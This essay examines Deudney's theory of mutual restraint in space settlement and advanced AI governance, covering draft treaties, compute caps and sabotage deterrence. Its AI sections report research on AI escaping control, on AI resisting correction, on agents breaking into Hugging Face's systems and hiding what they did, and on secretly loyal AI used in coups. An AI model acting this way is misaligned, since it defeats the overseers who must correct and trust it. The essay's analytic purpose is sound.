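The philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018, inspired by Deudney's then unpublished book. Torres thinks that settlers around many stars would evolve into beings with different minds, values and weapons, and would struggle to understand or trust one another. Messages between neighbouring stars take years, so no common government could keep the peace. Each civilisation would have reason to strike first, so Torres concludes that people should delay settlement for as long as possible. Torres stresses that distance blocks government, while Sandberg stresses that it blocks attack. By Deudney's definition, a lack of government is tolerable as long as nobody can do intense harm. Torres's argument therefore depends on weapons working between the stars when diplomacy does not, and nobody knows enough about such weapons to support that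 claim.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes solving the problem with an interplanetary federation that colonies would join from the start, as new American states joined the Union. It would keep the peace and guarantee settlers' rights. Deudney rejects this idea, citing the failure of plans for a federation of the British Empire. Crawford replies that a message reaches Mars in about 20 minutes, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787. But inspectors and police would still need months to reach Mars, so the federation could not quickly stop a member from building weapons.

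### What Deudney would allow

Deudney supports a good deal of space activity. He wants more satellites to monitor the climate and verify arms control agreements, more robotic science, and a stronger Outer Space Treaty, and he would abolish ballistic missiles. McKenna lists joint Mars missions, lunar bases and orbital debris removal among the projects he would have countries carry out together.

Deudney would forbid colonies on Mars and the asteroids, as well as very large structures in space. Milligan quotes his judgement that ambitious expansion is undesirable "for at least several centuries". Deudney told Crawford that he did not mean forever, since he accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive. In the 2016 interview, he compared cheaper access to space to cheaper uranium enrichment, an advance that makes something dangerous easier.

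### Settlement as insurance

The most popular argument for settlement is that humanity should not depend on a single planet for its survival. Globus lists five threats that could wipe out people confined to Earth: a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, a pandemic and runaway technology. He argues that settlements could survive most of these and help Earth recover. He complains that Deudney never compares the risks of a future with settlements to those of one without them.

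A colony can protect humanity from a catastrophe on Earth only if it can survive without Earth. Roy, who favours settlement, expects colonies to need fresh plants, animals and bacteria from Earth occasionally. A base on Mars might therefore give no real protection for centuries. By the time it could survive alone, it could also ignore Earth's laws and treaties, and the dangers Deudney fears would begin. Refuges on Earth could protect some people against several of the same threats much sooner.

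The two sides also count losses differently. If settlers on Mars destroyed life on Earth, billions of people would die but the species would continue. Advocates of settlement can say that it had then worked as insurance against extinction. *We the Living* (Ćirković, 2026) defends this way of thinking about humankind as a species. Deudney starts from the safety of living people, so for him a policy that makes such an attack possible has already failed.

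The New Atlantis also questions how far ahead policy should look. English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and Mars is so much harder to settle that a conflict there might take two or three times as long to develop. People would have a long time to notice trouble and respond. Deudney answers that expansion will be very difficult to stop once it is under way on a large scale. He is probably right that nobody could peacefully dissolve a colony of a million people. But governments can watch the first few thousand settlers and still change course, so they do not have to decide now for the next several centuries.

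### Who would enforce a ban?

A ban on settlement would be easy to monitor, because nobody can launch a colony in secret. But Law & Liberty asks what other countries would be willing to do if the United States or China decided to build one anyway. Cody Fenwick (2022) complains in *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* that Deudney never properly explains how much coercion it would take to keep people on Earth. Roy thinks only a totalitarian world government could suppress the dangerous technologies that worry Deudney, in which case the ban would create the hierarchy he wants to avoid.

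That conclusion is too strong for settlement, at least at first. Only a few countries and companies could attempt a colony, and nobody has one to give up. The Antarctic Treaty has kept a continent free of military bases since 1961 without a world government. A ban that had to last for centuries would be much harder to maintain, especially as rockets became cheaper and more countries could build them. Milligan thinks the level of danger makes little difference if there is no realistic way to give settlement up. He compares settlement to nuclear weapons, which he wishes people had given up before they became normal.

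### Space policy in 2026

Governments are planning missions to the Moon, and no such ban is in prospect. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to make that trip since 1972. An order that President Trump signed in December 2025 calls for an American landing by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. China plans to land people by 2030 and is preparing a research station with Russia. The American and Chinese-Russian bases are rival projects, though Deudney would welcome one that the three countries built together.

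According to QOSHE's *Mars Colonization and the Economic Future of SpaceX* (2026), Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wants a million people on Mars but now plans to settle the Moon first. SpaceX has not yet landed anything on Mars, but his plan calls for sending 1,000 ships with 100 people each whenever the planets line up, about every 26 months. Even if every ship arrived and nobody died or went home, reaching a million would take ten fleets over almost twenty years.

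Weapons in orbit are a nearer prospect. Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan, includes space-based interceptors, and the US Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts in November 2025. A satellite in low orbit spends only a few minutes above any launch site, so the system needs very many interceptors to keep a few within range. In *Dark Skies*, Deudney called an earlier scheme of this kind "starkly utopian" and predicted that rivals would disrupt it or build their own. China, the United States, India and Russia have each shown since 2007 that they can destroy a satellite. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was also developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denies.

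Treaty talks have achieved little. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A United Nations working group on preventing an arms race in space began meeting in 2025 and can continue until 2028. Its members have long disagreed about whether to start with a treaty against weapons in space, as Russia and China want, or with rules of responsible behaviour, as the United States and its allies have preferred.

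## Does advanced AI create the same two dangers?

Deudney worries that people on Earth could not stop space colonies from building dangerous artificial intelligence. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he thinks settlement would therefore make an AI catastrophe more likely. The publisher's description of his book lists "runaway artificial superintelligence" among the disasters that make people look to space for safety. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

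In January 2024, Deudney and Devanshu Singh published *Bounding Power ~ ∞*, an article in *Isonomia Quarterly* on the control of ASI, public safety and republican constitutionalism. Its title echoes Deudney's 2007 book. Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the article in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they suggest that ASI may be incompatible with democratic institutions and add that it would be a source of power so great that "effective bounds seem incredible".

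Most of the detailed work on AI, war and tyranny is by writers other than Deudney, and few of them use his terms. The claims that AI could put people in a first anarchy, or give a despot power that nobody can resist, are inferences from his theory.

### More harm, faster, from more people

Violence interdependence depends on how far, how fast and how badly actors can hurt each other. AI could affect all three and increase the number of people able to do serious harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

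Hacking seldom causes the bodily harm that Deudney's theory is about, but in June 2024 hackers disabled a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and the delays contributed to a patient's death. A long power cut across a region in winter could kill many more people, but no hacker has yet caused one.

Biological weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear war, and they need no missile. The evidence that AI helps beginners make them is weaker. In a mid-2025 trial, researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core steps. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but chance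 could explain the differences. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is little evidence of what a novice could do with the best ones now.

Among states, AI could upset nuclear deterrence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a country with better AI uses it to develop still better AI and other technologies, some of which might threaten its rivals' nuclear forces. In 2016, Deudney warned of one such threat, that computers and underwater drones could find missile submarines.

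By his definitions, AI has probably not created a first anarchy by itself, because hackers and novices with AI cannot yet destroy a country. The nuclear powers were already in a first anarchy, and AI could make it worse by giving one of them hope that it could strike without retaliation.

### Racing to superintelligence

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Some Americans want their country to win the second race almost regardless of the consequences. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire human-level AI.

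Katzke and Futerman argue against such a programme by granting its supporters' assumptions. They suppose that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. The advantage would be decisive only if ASI arrived too suddenly for rivals to catch up and could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Under these assumptions, a state must get past three barriers to win.

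The first danger is great-power war. If American ASI could soon disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres first. It might hope that hacking or a limited conventional strike would not provoke a nuclear reply. China could instead catch up by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Tight security against theft would therefore make an attack more likely, but without it the United States would lose its lead. The United States could avoid this problem only if China did not understand the importance of ASI, did not know how close the Americans were to building it, or thought it could win the race itself. In that last case, the race would be too close to leave time for extra work on safety.

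A state that avoided war could still lose control of its ASI, though Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They argue that an AI that escaped control and could defeat the world's strongest armies would threaten the country that built it too. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would also give engineers very little time to work out how to control the AI.

The last barrier is concentrated power. The company, official or agency that controlled the artificial superintelligence would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy could destroy that democracy in the United States.

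A government might still decide to race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own ASI will escape control and threaten human survival. But they also see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not, with results they consider equally bad. Racing is then the smaller risk, unless both countries can agree to hold back. The paper represents the choice with these made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better:

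| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

Here each country does best by copying the other. The United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that China will too. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to exceed one half. If the payoff were more than 10, each country would do better to race whatever the other did. Supporters of a race tend to see the situation this way.

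Some experts doubt that any AI would confer such an advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that armies, governments and companies would struggle to put even the best model to use. He calls the opposing view "the singularity delusion". If he is right, there is much less reason to race or to attack a rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals could probably keep up if progress were gradual. Their argument is therefore a good reply to people who expect a sudden, decisive lead, but it does not show that such a lead is likely.

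### Rulers who need nobody's help

Dictators have always depended on people who could refuse them. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers to watch 16 million people. Deudney's nuclear union also relies on people's ability to refuse, because it needs officers who will disobey illegal orders.

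AI could free rulers from this dependence, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could give its models secret loyalties, which might go unnoticed until governments and armies relied on those models. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and develop weapons.

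*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a hypothetical official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who controls the first ASI and decides to take over. If the president sends troops to seize the data centres, the ASI defeats them. If Congress orders the agency to hand over control, the official can refuse. In Deudney's terms, the centre would be stronger than all the members combined, so no division of legal authority could restrain it. But an AI in a data centre needs electricity, which an army could cut off. The scenario therefore works only if the ASI already controls weapons or can stop the army from acting. No AI in 2026 is known to be able to do that.

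Power could also concentrate without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar points out that workers' labour is valuable and nobody can seize it. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could live on revenue from AI companies, much as some autocracies live on oil, and would have less need to please their citizens. Elections might continue while biased AI systems helped choose the candidates. Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries for humans would still work at the speed of AI.

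This resembles Hintze's account of Prussia, where kings stopped listening to assemblies once they no longer needed them to raise taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could instead bring abundance and "unprecedented human freedom".

A state weakened by AI could be dangerous too. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only where the state and society are strong enough to check each other. AI could help a state watch and control everyone, which would produce a "despotic Leviathan". If private groups gained more from AI than the state did, people might stop accepting the state's authority, which would produce an "absent Leviathan".

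These are close to Deudney's hierarchy and anarchy, though the corridor concerns a single country and his theory also covers relations between countries. Bullock and colleagues pay particular attention to decisions now left to officials' discretion. An official who can bend a rule to help someone can also refuse to apply a cruel one, and automation could remove that safeguard.

### How far governments direct AI companies

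On 2 June 2026 Ferguson wrote that neither AI race was regulated in any meaningful sense. He observed that the US government had resisted individual states' attempts to regulate AI and had left the matter to Congress. The government has, however, used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips.

The government has also pressed a company to remove limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which led to a lawsuit. China's controls are older and broader. Since 2023 it has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and to make their output reflect "core socialist values".

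Republican security theory does not imply that all government direction of companies is bad. The state and a powerful company can restrain each other if the state can block a dangerous model and the company can refuse a government contract. The danger of hierarchy grows if officials can give companies orders that neither courts nor legislators can overrule.

### Would several powers survive?

Mutual restraint needs several centres of power, none able to overpower the rest. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether ASI would lead to one centre of power or many. They treat AI systems, rather than states, as the centres of power, and assume that each system seeks power for its own goals.

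In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading AI attacks its only rival as soon as it can. It wins if it can prepare the attack in less time than its rival needs to catch up and build a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. A rival 10 days behind will be ready on day 25 and survive, but one 20 days behind will not be ready until day 35. They also give an example in which someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take only days. With the example's illustrative probabilities, the chance that a single AI prevails is at least 92 percent.

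Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for people than one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI probably won't share them, but about ten in a hundred will, and people could form alliances with those ten. This argument works only if the AIs' values vary independently. If companies use similar training methods, the same mistake could affect all hundred. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could be civilian casualties in a long war among AIs.

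Power is already lopsided between countries. In a 2025 count of AI supercomputers, the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance and China had 15 percent. China has plenty of electricity, but its leading maker of AI chips, Huawei, produces far fewer than the American company Nvidia. If computing capacity translated directly into force, the United States could overpower all other countries combined.

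China is much closer in the quality of its models, with its best only some months behind the American leaders. That lag might be decisive if an AI could disarm a nuclear power in days, but it would matter much less if doing so took years of building weapons. The leading American company's closest rivals are other American companies, so several advanced AIs may well exist at once. But that would not keep power divided if the US government took control of them all.

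*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China in AI research but not "at centralization", and that a democracy should therefore keep its AI plural. It also accepts that nobody should give "an unverified stranger" AI that could help make a pathogen. This is a serious problem for mutual restraint, because spreading AI widely makes it harder for one ruler to dominate but also gives more people the means to kill. One general-purpose model may be useful for both domination and killing.

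### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that much research on governing AI treats advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. The comparison is reasonable for the chips, which are scarce, physical and hard to make, but it fails for the models that run on them. Someone who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one, and the owner may notice the loss, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and lets the thief run as many copies as the available chips allow. A government that promised to delete a model could hide a copy on a few storage drives.

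Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Companies compete for customers and investors, so they may release a model that a cautious government would have held back. Their own interests can also lead them to resist a government's demands.

A country would lose far more in daily life by giving up advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons, because people use AI in nearly every field, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, since the companies most likely to build ASI also sell AI to the public and use much the same chips and research for both. TIME adds that AI may automate its own research. A bomb cannot help design a better bomb, so an early lead in AI could grow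 in a way that America's four-year atomic monopoly did not.

AI may also act on aims that nobody gave it. Nuclear weapons need people to fire them, but Katzke and Futerman point out that an ASI could act by itself, which is part of what would make it useful to an army. Even if engineers specified its goals well, training might leave it with somewhat different ones. A sufficiently intelligent system might also seek power as a means to almost any goal, even a seemingly harmless one.

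Deudney's argument that unrestrained violent power makes people insecure would apply to an AI as well as to a ruler. His remedy is harder to apply to an AI, because it relies on threats that work against people and states. A court can jail a minister, and a government that breaks a treaty puts its cities and citizens at risk. Either punishment might do little to deter an AI with copies running in a dozen countries.

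## Mutual restraint over advanced AI, and its rivals

Deudney's nuclear union would stop both its members and its common institutions from keeping weapons ready for use. Applied to AI, the same principle would limit everyone's largest systems, including those of the strongest member and the union itself. This application to AI is an inference from his nuclear proposals.

### What the union would contain

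All members would accept a limit on how powerful an AI anyone may build. The leading country would have to accept it too, because a member that exceeded the limit might become stronger than the rest combined. The common body could employ inspectors but could not have a better AI than its members, because it could use an AI meant for catching cheats to rule the states it inspected. Without a superior AI, the inspectors would miss more violations.

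Some uses below the ceiling, such as designing viruses or planning attacks, would still be dangerous. These would need consent from several authorities, for example the company that owns the model, a national regulator and foreign inspectors. Hardware could enforce part of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mention two methods. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Or new chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.

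Deudney proposed a global agency that could block a nuclear launch but not order one. The licences are closer to that idea than the switches, which would let one government cripple another's data centres because of a false alarm or a trade dispute.

Each member would also write the ceiling into its own law, so that engineers and officials who broke it could be tried in their own country's courts. This matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because private companies build the leading models. In 1998, Congress similarly passed a law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. Like the nuclear union, such laws would have the weakness of relying on independent courts.

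### Can chips play the part of plutonium?

A ceiling needs something that inspectors can count. Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium, and most of Scher and colleagues' plan relies on these chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. The data centres that hold them are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of the large centres are.

Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared, inspected site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The proposal would also cap training runs at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the largest cluster allowed outside an inspected site would take almost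 two years to reach the cap.

But the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations.

| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
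|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 100 weeks |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 33 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

A single discovery can do more. By one estimate, the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, brought a sevenfold saving. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and chips. They count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and suggest that governments interview them and keep track of where they work. An American law of 1946 set a precedent by making information about atomic weapons secret by default. But inspectors cannot take an inventory of ideas, and a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a useful one.

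Limits on training also do not cover models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues admit that checking how people use a finished model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. They thought the models available in August 2025 were too weak for this to matter much, but models have improved a great deal since.

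Chips are therefore a reasonable controlled material for a few years, and a worse one for every year that research continues.

### A draft treaty

Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used to build an AI system in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote a much more detailed draft, with 15 articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some leading models had already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters to declared sites.

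The draft divides power between the United States and China. They would be the initial members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections or block a training run on the other's soil. The technical body would have no army and no AI above the ceiling, though it could demand copies of the models it supervised. In an emergency, its director could change the limits unilaterally, but only for thirty days.

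The draft concentrates power in the United States and China. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, so a country that disliked the terms could not stay out and carry on as before. The technical body would have to give all its information to Washington and Beijing, but not to the other members. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects who has power in AI, and that a small council can act quickly. More countries could join the council later, but until then the two governments would restrain each other while the rest of the world was subject to something close to hierarchy.

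Mutual restraint is also harder with only two members, because no third member can break a deadlock. A surprise inspection would need the council's consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946.

Under the draft, a member that had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build ASI could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if its verdict also required consensus, the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself.

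A member could leave with twelve months' notice. It would first have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build ASI. In Deudney's nuclear union, the right to leave is a check on the centre. These conditions would make it a very weak check here, but looser ones would let any country quit and start racing to build ASI.

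Governments would also gain power over their own people, since they would watch researchers and control most computing. Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could abuse this power, but reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build ASI and between one and ten people will control it. The reply is persuasive if ASI is close and controllable. If it is decades away, governments would have the new powers long before anyone faced the danger that justified them.

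### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the AI powers.

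Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI.
2. If so, China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

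He gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument with three plausible steps can have an unlikely conclusion.

China could start with cyberattacks or hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Missile strikes would come much later, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, meant to destroy electronics, would come last. Critics doubt that China would go far enough, because an attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war and because China might expect to catch up by copying American models.

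Another objection is that nobody can say when sabotage should begin. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can enlarge its data centres gradually without ever taking a step that clearly justifies an attack. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet must do before someone shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Small acts of sabotage could also show where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate.

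If this arrangement worked, it would prevent hierarchy among states, one of Deudney's two dangers, because no state could dominate the others and it would not set a ruler over them. But it would leave states in anarchy, the other danger, and give them a reason to keep attacks ready. It also would not help people whose own government used AI against them if other governments did not feel threatened.

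Sabotage deterrence also creates conflicting demands on security policy. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard model weights closely so that terrorists cannot steal them. Delaney points out that a supporter of sabotage deterrence should want data centres that foreign governments can still spy on and hack. But a weakness that Chinese intelligence can exploit may also be open to a criminal gang.

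Delaney thinks that even if a threat of sabotage succeeded, the two countries would need to verify each other's restraint, or each would be tempted to build ASI secretly. Sabotage deterrence is therefore more likely to lead to a treaty than to replace one, and the draft by Scher and colleagues contains both.

### One project for everyone

Governments could also end the race by closing every advanced AI project except one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted might lead to something similar, since they suggest a globally monitored project could be one condition for lifting the ban.

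A single project would remove the danger of a race and might be able to stop others from building new weapons. It is less clear what would restrain the project itself. Member governments could vote on its work, withhold money or require several officials to approve each important command. They could also spread its chips across many countries so that no host could train a model alone, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants. But a member that secretly copied the finished model would need far fewer chips to run it than the project needed to train it.

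These checks work only while the project depends on its members. If its AI could defend itself and run its own factories, a vote to cut off its funding would have no effect.

The remaining check would be inside the AI. Delaney considers whether the United States could train a dominant AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build a replacement without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this limit. Foreign governments would also have to believe that the training had worked and that nobody had hidden an exception. If the training did work, the people who wrote the rule would impose it on everyone who came after them, and a mistake in it might be permanent because the AI would resist attempts to correct it.

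### Dispersal without limits

The opposite policy is to publish the best models and let everyone use them. No company or government would then have a monopoly, and many more people could look for flaws and build defences. This policy protects against a single ruler better than any other that needs no agreement between states.

Deterrence does badly against the other danger, because a government can deter a few rivals it can identify but not thousands of unknown groups. Defenders would also have to prepare for every cheap weapon an AI could design. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually make computer networks safe, but expect attackers to be ahead for a period. Nobody can withdraw a published model if that period goes badly.

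Dispersal may not even keep power divided. Anyone can download a published model, but a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a village school can. If AI did most of the fighting and the work, the owners of the chips could dominate people who had the same software.

| Arrangement | Danger from armed rivals | Danger from a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Common limits | Lower while inspectors can find cheats | Lower if the limits bind the strongest members and the common body |
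| Threatened sabotage | High, since a misjudged attack could start a war | Lower between states, unchanged inside them |
| Single project | Lowest, if nobody can build a competitor | Highest |
| Dispersal | Highest | Lower at first, then dependent on who owns the chips |

Common limits do best in theory, partly because the table shows how they would work if states agreed to them. They would also allow some dispersal, since companies could still publish models too weak to help with mass killing.

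### If a few people can kill millions

Restraint among states may not be enough if small groups can cause deaths on the scale of a war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make with glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have deterred everyone with a grudge, and cities would soon have been destroyed.

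The more people who can make such a weapon, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If a thousand people can make it, the chance that any of them will use it is about 0.1 percent, but if ten million can, about ten of them will.

Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need much stronger global governance and policing that could stop almost anyone before they acted. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for suspicious behaviour. He does not claim to have shown that a technology dangerous enough to require such measures exists. But if one does, Deudney's remedy looks too weak, because it restrains governments and the danger comes from individuals. A state that could watch everyone all the time would also be the hierarchy that Deudney fears.

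Supporters of mutual restraint have a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, because governments can then police a few hundred sites and the companies that run them, and leave homes alone. Governments can apply the same approach to other bottlenecks, for example by requiring firms that make DNA to order to check what they are making and for whom.

Policing can also stay national. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but did not create a world police force to enforce them. Under common limits, each member would police its own territory, inspectors from other members would check that it did so, and its own courts could stop it from going too far.

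This reply may work only for a limited time, because if the computation required keeps falling, people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They propose stopping the research that makes such training possible before that happens. If that failed, a union of states would have to choose between intrusive policing and a growing risk of mass killing, and Deudney's theory offers no easy way to avoid the choice. Relying on national policing could also let one careless or corrupt member endanger all the others.

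### Speed, sudden leads and AI members

Shared decisions take time. Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order. Even if the council agreed at once, almost a week could pass before inspectors got in. At the chip speed the paper estimates, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

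Crossing that ceiling would not produce ASI, since several 2025 models had already crossed it. A run a thousand times larger would take the same data centre about 16 weeks, which would leave time to respond. But inspectors would have to be on site throughout, with the power to stop a run, because a complaint afterwards could come too late.

Members could gain more time by destroying their chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for ASI. They rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Slow rebuilding would also leave honest members helpless against one that had hidden chips, just as the recessed nuclear deterrent would leave them helpless against a cheater.

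A sudden lead could also come from a discovery. Suppose a Chinese researcher finds a way to train models with a hundredth of the usual computation. The draft would require China to report and contain the discovery, and the technical body would pass the report to the United States. That would prevent a Chinese lead but give a second government a way to evade the limits. China might instead conceal the discovery. It would still need chips to use the method, and inspectors who read the code before a large training run might notice something new, but they would miss a method efficient enough for a small cluster.

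AI systems might become powerful enough to count as parties to mutual restraint. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet 2026) treats some of them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. It proposes checks and balances among all four, drawing on federalism and the separation of powers. It claims only that these systems already shape decisions about jobs, loans and information, not that they are persons or conscious. Its proposals assume a liberal democracy, so they offer little guidance on relations between the United States and China.

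AI systems could check governments that relied on them by refusing illegal orders, which would take over part of the role that Deudney gives to disobedient officers. But whoever trained the systems would decide which orders counted as illegal. Making an AI a full member of a union would be much harder. One model can run as a million copies, so it is unclear how many votes it should have, and the other members would need some reason to believe its promises.

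Recent evidence suggests that, for now, AI systems are better candidates for joint restraint than for membership in a federal union. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel, which has 40 experts and a mandate from the UN General Assembly, does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

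### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted an international ceiling on AI training, but after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

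Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help inspectors later, because two countries can hardly enforce a common limit if they measure AI differently.

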